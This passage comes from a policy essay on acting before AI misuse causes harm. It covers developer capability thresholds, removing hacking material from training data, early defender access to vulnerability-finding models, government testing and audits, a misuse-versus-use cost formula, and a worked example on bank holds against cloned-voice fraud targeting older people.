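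The line between legitimate use and misuse is less clear in hacking. A security tester and a criminal can ask the same model to look for the same weakness in the same system, and ARTEX itself was meant for the tester. The difference is whether the system's owner has given permission, which a model cannot detect from the request. To separate the two, a developer has to know who its customers are and what they are authorised to test. Nobody can check this for everyone who downloads an open-weight model.

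## Ways of acting on an AI misuse forecast before the harm

Developers lose control of an open-weight model once they release it, but until then they can test it, change it or withhold it. Governments and likely victims can also prepare early. In the earlier cases they mostly did not, because they lacked a motive, legal authority or technical means, or because nobody had agreed on when to act. Developers and governments have begun using several measures that could address these problems, but most are too new for anyone to know how much misuse they have prevented.

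### Deciding in advance what would trigger a safeguard

A threshold rule specifies when to act, which John Miller's undated drone forecast did not. The developer sets a dangerous capability as the threshold and names the safeguards that a model with that capability would need. It then tests each new model, and if it judges that the model has reached the threshold, it delays release until the safeguards are ready.

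Anthropic applied such a rule in September 2026, when it assessed Claude Mythos 5.1 for biological weapons risk. It judged that the model had reached the lower threshold, CB-1, which covers help with known weapons, but not the higher one, CB-2, which covers new weapons. In November it judged that Mythos 5.2 had not reached CB-2 either.

The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) quotes some of the evidence for the November judgement in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*. In one exercise, participants had 16 hours to complete a scientific task with the model's help, and 27 of the 32 said they could not have done it in that time without the model. Graders estimated that reproducing the work unaided would take 15 working days, up from 8.4 for work done with an earlier model. But no team's report scored more than 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and the model often overestimated how original its ideas were.

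The model therefore saved a lot of time on plans that probably would not have worked. Mowshowitz agreed that the model had not reached the higher threshold, but wanted to know what result would have counted as reaching it. He expects someone will eventually overcome the models' weaknesses, and is "not convinced that this methodology will catch that day in advance".

This doubt is reasonable. Regular tests track steady progress well, but a model's poor judgement could improve sharply in the next one, or a skilled user could find a way to compensate for it after release. The best protection is to add safeguards some way below the threshold. Anthropic did this to some extent in September, when it acknowledged "some uncertainty" about its judgement and kept the biological safeguards from its previous model.

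A threshold rule is also only as reliable as the company that applies it. Anthropic writes its own thresholds, and its *Risk Report* (2026) lists a recent change to the one for novel weapons. Such a change may be an improvement, but a company under commercial pressure could also move a threshold it was about to cross. Staff can also fail to apply a safeguard. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, reports that the company's bioweapon filters were off for 133 million exchanges with contractors over 11 months. To its credit, Anthropic disclosed the lapse itself, but the lapse took a long time to correct.

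Some evidence suggests that monitoring finds suspicious users. CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI* reported in September that Anthropic had blocked scientists whose use of its models could have supported biological weapons development. The report doesn't show how many such users Anthropic missed.

### Leaving hacking material out of training

Filters and monitoring work only when the developer runs the model. An open-weight model needs a safeguard that stays in every downloaded copy, much as an immobiliser is built into a car. One option is to leave dangerous material out of the training data.

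The Chinese company Moonshot removed cyberattack material while developing Kimi K3.1 Pro, which lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%, according to *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026). Its predecessor, Kimi K3, had scored 33%. The removal therefore cancelled about a sixth of the gain over K3, and the released model was still far better at hacking than K3.

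The small effect has at least two plausible causes. *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) notes that Moonshot built the model on the same base as K3 and mainly changed the later stages of training, so anything the base had learned about hacking probably remained. Finding flaws in software also draws on general programming skill, which every AI developer wants to improve.

Removing training data may work better when a dangerous ability depends on a particular kind of example. *Protecting Society from AI Misuse* (Anderljung and Hazell, 2023) points out that developers removed sexual images from the training data of DALL-E 2 and Stable Diffusion 2.0. Further training can undo the effect in an open-weight model. The evidence so far supports removal as a modest, inexpensive safeguard, but nobody has shown that it reduces actual attacks.

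### Giving defenders a head start

American police got counter-drone equipment years after hobbyists got drones. For hacking, Anthropic is trying to equip the defenders first through Project Glasswing, which it started in April 2026. Selected companies and open-source projects use Anthropic's Mythos models to find flaws in their software before attackers do. Anthropic also scans open-source software and reports flaws to the maintainers, who are often volunteers.

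Large companies appear to have benefited. *Disclosed CVEs* (Emberson, 2026) counts about 1,300 serious flaws that notable organisations disclosed in June 2026, 3.5 times the monthly record before Mythos. Companies normally disclose a flaw when they have a fix for it, so the increase suggests that more flaws were being fixed as well as found. Anthropic says that one release from the security company Palo Alto Networks contained more than five times the usual number of fixes.

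Open-source projects have been much slower. A critical review, VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), examined Anthropic's public ledger of flaws as it stood on 2 November. The ledger listed 217 flaws as fixed, and Anthropic had reported 4,866 more to maintainers, according to Poireault's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026). Only 15 of the fixes had appeared since early September. A later count in EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security Issues* (2026) gives 629 fixed out of 5,087, or 12%, compared with 4% in the ledger. Most of the reported flaws were still open on either count.

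The review is too harsh in some respects. It compares the 217 fixes with all 37,966 of Anthropic's findings, but most of these are unconfirmed candidates. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Dashboard Lists 37,966 Vulnerability Candidates, 6,009 Confirmed Valid* (2026) reports that outside reviewers had checked 6,376 of them and confirmed 6,009. Cornelißen (2026) also points out in *Glasswing* that the ledger omits fixes that partners such as Microsoft and Cisco make to their own products.

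Reports of software flaws burden maintainers, however, because a volunteer spends almost as much time on an inaccurate report as on an accurate one. Anthropic said in October that it was short of people to check its findings, and it has sent nearly 5,000 unchecked reports to maintainers who asked for everything in bulk. The maintainer of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, rejected 19 of 34 reports, confirmed six as minor flaws and had yet to assess the other nine.

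Maintainers will soon have less time as well. Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) cuts the period before the company publishes a flaw from 90 days to 30 for serious flaws and 45 for others. Anthropic is making the change, which takes effect in 2027, because AI makes other people more likely to find the same flaw, according to *Anthropic vulnerability disclosure deadline drops to 30 days for serious bugs* (Zorz, 2026). Suppose an attacker has a 1% chance each month of finding the flaw independently. Over three months the chance is about 3%, and secrecy protects users fairly well. If AI raises the monthly chance to 20%, the three-month chance is 49%, and users who haven't heard about the flaw can't protect themselves.

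Early access has thus given defenders enough warning, but they now lack the capacity to make repairs. Todd, in *Anthropic Widens Access to Bug-Hunting AI. Remediating Is Still the Hard Part*, describes experts reaching the same view in October, when Anthropic reorganised its access for defenders into three tiers. Open-weight models are only a few months behind the best closed ones, so a head start does little for a project that has nobody to install the fixes. Paying maintainers would probably now prevent more misuse than finding another 10,000 flaws.

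### Telling governments what a model can do

Officials often learned the scale of misuse late. British police, for example, discovered how criminals used EncroChat only after investigators broke into the network. If developers had to report a model's dangerous capabilities, a government could learn about them before criminals did.

President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required developers of the most powerful AI models to share their safety test results with the federal government, but President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. A California law that took effect in January 2026 requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and to report critical safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days. Incident reports help officials respond, but only after something has gone wrong.

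Governments can also test a model themselves. UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes a joint evaluation by the British and American government institutes for AI testing. Moonshot, a Chinese company, had put Kimi K3 online on 16 July and planned to publish the model's files by 27 July. According to The Decoder, the institutes found that it was well behind the leading American models at hacking but ahead of an earlier leading open-weight model, and that its safeguards did not block requests for help with attacks. Moonshot published the files anyway, and neither government had the authority to stop it.

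A report is useful only if it reaches somebody who can act on it. A proposed single office would receive all the reports and pass each to an agency with a prepared response, such as a health agency for biology or a financial regulator for fraud. The office's designers would have to keep the threshold for reporting fairly high, or officials would face the same backlog as open-source maintainers. The designers would also have to protect companies' secrets, because a company that expects a leak will report as late as it can.

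### Audits and legal powers arranged in advance

Legislators could shorten delays like the one New York's police faced over drones by granting a power early, allowing its use only under a stated condition, and funding the training at the same time. The European ban on nudification tools partly follows this pattern because it covers tools that nobody has built yet.

The law that added the ban also postponed the EU AI Act's rules for high-risk systems, such as those that employers use to select staff, to December 2027 and August 2028, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). But developers of the most capable general-purpose models have been required to assess and reduce serious risks since August 2025.

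The American federal approach is voluntary. Companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence (the administration's name for all AI) with President Trump on 29 September 2026. According to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, so companies may hire auditors before anyone has decided what the auditors should check.

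The main weakness of threshold rules is that developers judge themselves. Outside audits could correct this, but it is too early to know whether they will. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett et al., 2024) examined five international security agreements and concluded that verification is essential. The Biological Weapons Convention has no formal inspections, and the Soviet Union secretly developed biological weapons until defectors exposed it. Nuclear treaties between the United States and Russia provided for inspections, but Russia stopped allowing them.

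A government has more power over a company than over a rival country, but AI auditors need much the same things as weapons inspectors. They have to see unreleased models and unfavourable test results, and somebody has to be able to penalise a company that refuses. A company can also leave a voluntary agreement when it becomes inconvenient, just as DJI dropped its own geofencing.

### When is it right to restrict a capability?

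Anderljung and Hazell describe misuse as a "Misuse Chain" in which somebody obtains a capability and misuses it, the misuse causes harm, and others respond. They generally prefer interventions late in the chain, when more is known about what a person has done.

"Protecting Society from AI Misuse" argues that restricting a capability is warranted when later measures are not enough, the potential harm is high, and the restriction can target misuse without blocking much lawful use. The design of new toxins meets these conditions, because chemical attacks are hard to defend against and the harm could be severe. Deceptive emails aimed at particular people meet them less well, because they can look just like ordinary marketing and a filter would block many lawful messages. For these emails, the paper suggests logging suspicious requests and investigating users who make them repeatedly.

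They also give a formula for what they call the Misuse-Use Tradeoff:

(misuses × average harm) / (uses × average value) × (share of misuses caught × effect on each) / (share of uses caught × effect on each)

Together, the terms give the ratio of the harm a restriction prevents to the lawful value it destroys. A ratio above 1 favours the restriction, before counting the cost of running it.

As an invented example, suppose people make 100 million lawful requests to a model, each worth one unit of value, and 1,000 malicious ones. A filter catches 90% of the malicious requests and prevents 80% of the harm those would have caused. It also catches 1% of the lawful requests, which then lose half their value.

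| Average harm from one malicious request | Harm prevented | Lawful value lost | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 360,000 | 500,000 | 0.72 |
| 50,000 | 36 million | 500,000 | 72 |

The filter stops a million lawful requests along with 900 malicious ones, so more than 99.9% of the requests it stops are lawful. It is still well worth having if each misuse does great harm, as it might in biology, but not if the typical misuse is minor fraud. Nobody has reliable figures for most real cases, so the formula is mainly useful for finding out which number people disagree about.

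Security researchers have long objected to protecting a system by hiding how it works. *The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"* (Hall, Mundahl and Park, 2025) traces the objection to the nineteenth-century cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs, who held that a system should stay secure even if the enemy knows its design. Secrecy can make an attack harder, but a company that relies on it may not notice its own mistakes. Outsiders find flaws that insiders miss, and publishing the flaws teaches other designers what to avoid. Yet many AI companies' terms of service prohibit or discourage outside research into their systems' flaws.

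Anderljung and Hazell say that restrictions often work best when people don't know the details, just as speed cameras work best when drivers don't know where they are. This only partly conflicts with the view of Hall and colleagues, who accept secrecy as an extra layer of protection and favour telling the developer about a flaw privately before publishing it. A developer could therefore publish its test results, describe its safeguards in general terms and let outside researchers attack them, while keeping the exact detection rules private.

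The security researchers' argument supports outside scrutiny more strongly than releasing a model's files. Publishing a software flaw is usually safe in the end because the maker can issue a fix, but nobody can recall an open-weight model once it is released.

### The costs of acting early

Early safeguards inconvenience users first. When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5, it said that it had set the safeguards cautiously, so they would catch some harmless requests, and that they triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions. When a biology question triggered them, the system switched to a less capable model. In August, Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) announced an update that cut these switches by about 85% in testing, with the largest benefit for everyday questions such as how to interpret a laboratory result. Most of the earlier switches had probably protected nobody.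 But the company could correct the error within months, which is a good reason to start with a strict safeguard on a hosted model and relax it later.

A less visible drawback is that a few companies decide who may use a powerful tool. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes one model with two levels of safeguards. Anyone can use Fable, but organisations working in security or biomedical research have to apply for Mythos. Vetting makes the restriction more precise, but it also lets a private company choose which hospitals and security firms get Mythos. A small firm in a poor country may find it harder to prove its good intentions than a large American one.

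Safeguards can also serve a company's own interests. Willison's *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know* drew attention to a limit on requests to develop advanced AI models, which Anthropic had designed to be invisible to users. Anthropic said it wanted to avoid speeding up AI development by others, but the limit would also have hindered its competitors. Anthropic later revised its documentation to say that this safeguard no longer differed in kind from its others. Users and regulators should at least be able to see that a restriction exists, because they can't challenge one they don't know about.

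A company that bears little of the harm from misuse may drop a voluntary safeguard as soon as customers complain or a competitor offers the same product without it. A legal minimum stops competitors from gaining customers by leaving the safeguard out. But mistakes are harder to correct once they are written into law, so the minimum should cover only safeguards that have already worked somewhere at a tolerable cost.

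### A worked example: cloned voices and older people

Criminals already use AI to imitate people's voices, so a useful forecast has to be about how widespread this will become. Suppose someone predicts that by the end of 2027, fraud groups will routinely phone people over 70 in Britain, imitating a relative's voice to ask for an urgent bank transfer. This forecast specifies the offenders, the method and a date, so the next step is to work out what would stop the calls.

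| Control point | Who acts, and under what authority | Trigger | Main cost | Review or end | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Design | Voice-cloning companies check the speaker's consent, under their own terms of service | Listeners can't tell a clone from the real person | Exclusion of people who can no longer speak | Yearly; ends if free tools make it pointless | Some companies do it; a legal duty is only proposed |
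| Sale | The same companies check customers' identity, under contract | One account clones an unusual number of voices | Loss of privacy, and paperwork for small studios | Lapses after a year unless it has caught misuse | Proposed |
| Use | Banks delay suspicious payments, under existing law | Fraud passes the level at which delays are worthwhile | Late lawful payments | Every six months; ends after a year below that level | The power exists; the trigger is proposed |
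| Response | Banks reimburse victims and police trace the money, under existing rules and powers | A victim reports the fraud | Higher costs for banks, and some false claims | Yearly, using published losses | In force |

The consent check is the cheapest measure to start early. Before cloning a voice, a company can ask the speaker to read out a new sentence, which a stranger with only an old recording cannot do. Companies would need an exception for patients who recorded their voices before losing them to illness. Voluntary adoption has been patchy. In 2025 Consumer Reports, an American consumer organisation, found that four of the six companies it examined had no such technical check. Companies also can't enforce the check on open-weight voice models, so it would mainly stop casual offenders.

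Identity checks at the point of sale have less evidence behind them. An organised group can spread its work over many accounts or use stolen identities, while an honest audiobook studio might clone dozens of voices in a month. It would be sensible to try the checks on the heaviest users first and stop if no misuse turns up.

Banks can delay suspicious payments whichever voice model the criminals use. British banks may already hold a payment for up to 72 hours if they have reasonable grounds to suspect fraud. Suppose, with invented figures, that a bank holds the 20,000 riskiest payments by older customers each year, at a cost of £25 each in staff time and inconvenience, or £500,000. Suppose also that these include 60% of the frauds, and that half of the customers being defrauded cancel once their payment is held. If the average fraud takes £4,000, the policy saves an average of £1,200 per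 attempted fraud. Its savings then exceed its cost when there are more than about 417 attempted frauds a year.

At 300 frauds a year, the bank would save only £360,000 and should not yet hold the payments. At 900, it would save £1.08 million. The bank can therefore build and test the system now, without deciding whether the forecast is right, and switch it on after any quarter with more than about 105 frauds.

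A bank might still wait too long if it chose the trigger itself. Since October 2024, Britain has required banks to reimburse most victims of this kind of fraud, up to £85,000, with the sending and receiving banks each paying half. A sending bank that bore the whole cost of the delays but received only half the savings would wait for about 830 frauds before acting, so a regulator should set the trigger. Anderljung and Hazell give the similar example of an American law that limits a cardholder's liability for unauthorised charges to $50 and so encourages card companies to invest in security. American banks have less reason to stop a transfer that a customer was tricked into making, because they generally don't have to refund it.

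There is some evidence that banks can interrupt such frauds. Anthropic reports that one bank used a Mythos model to help stop a fraudulent $1.5 million transfer after a criminal broke into a customer's email and made spoof phone calls. This is a single success that the model's developer chose to publish, so it doesn't show how many frauds the bank missed.

Families can also agree that when a caller claims to be a relative and asks for money, they will hang up and call back on a number they already know. This costs almost nothing and needs no new authority, but a frightened grandparent may forget to do it, so banks should not refuse to reimburse victims for failing to call back.

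Someone also needs to collect data for each measure's review. An expiry date alone, like the one Congress kept extending for federal drone powers, does not ensure that legislators will find out whether a measure works. In the voice-cloning case, banks could publish the number of frauds attempted, payments held and customers who cancelled. If the holds caught few frauds, the regulator could end them without deciding whether the original forecast had been wrong.
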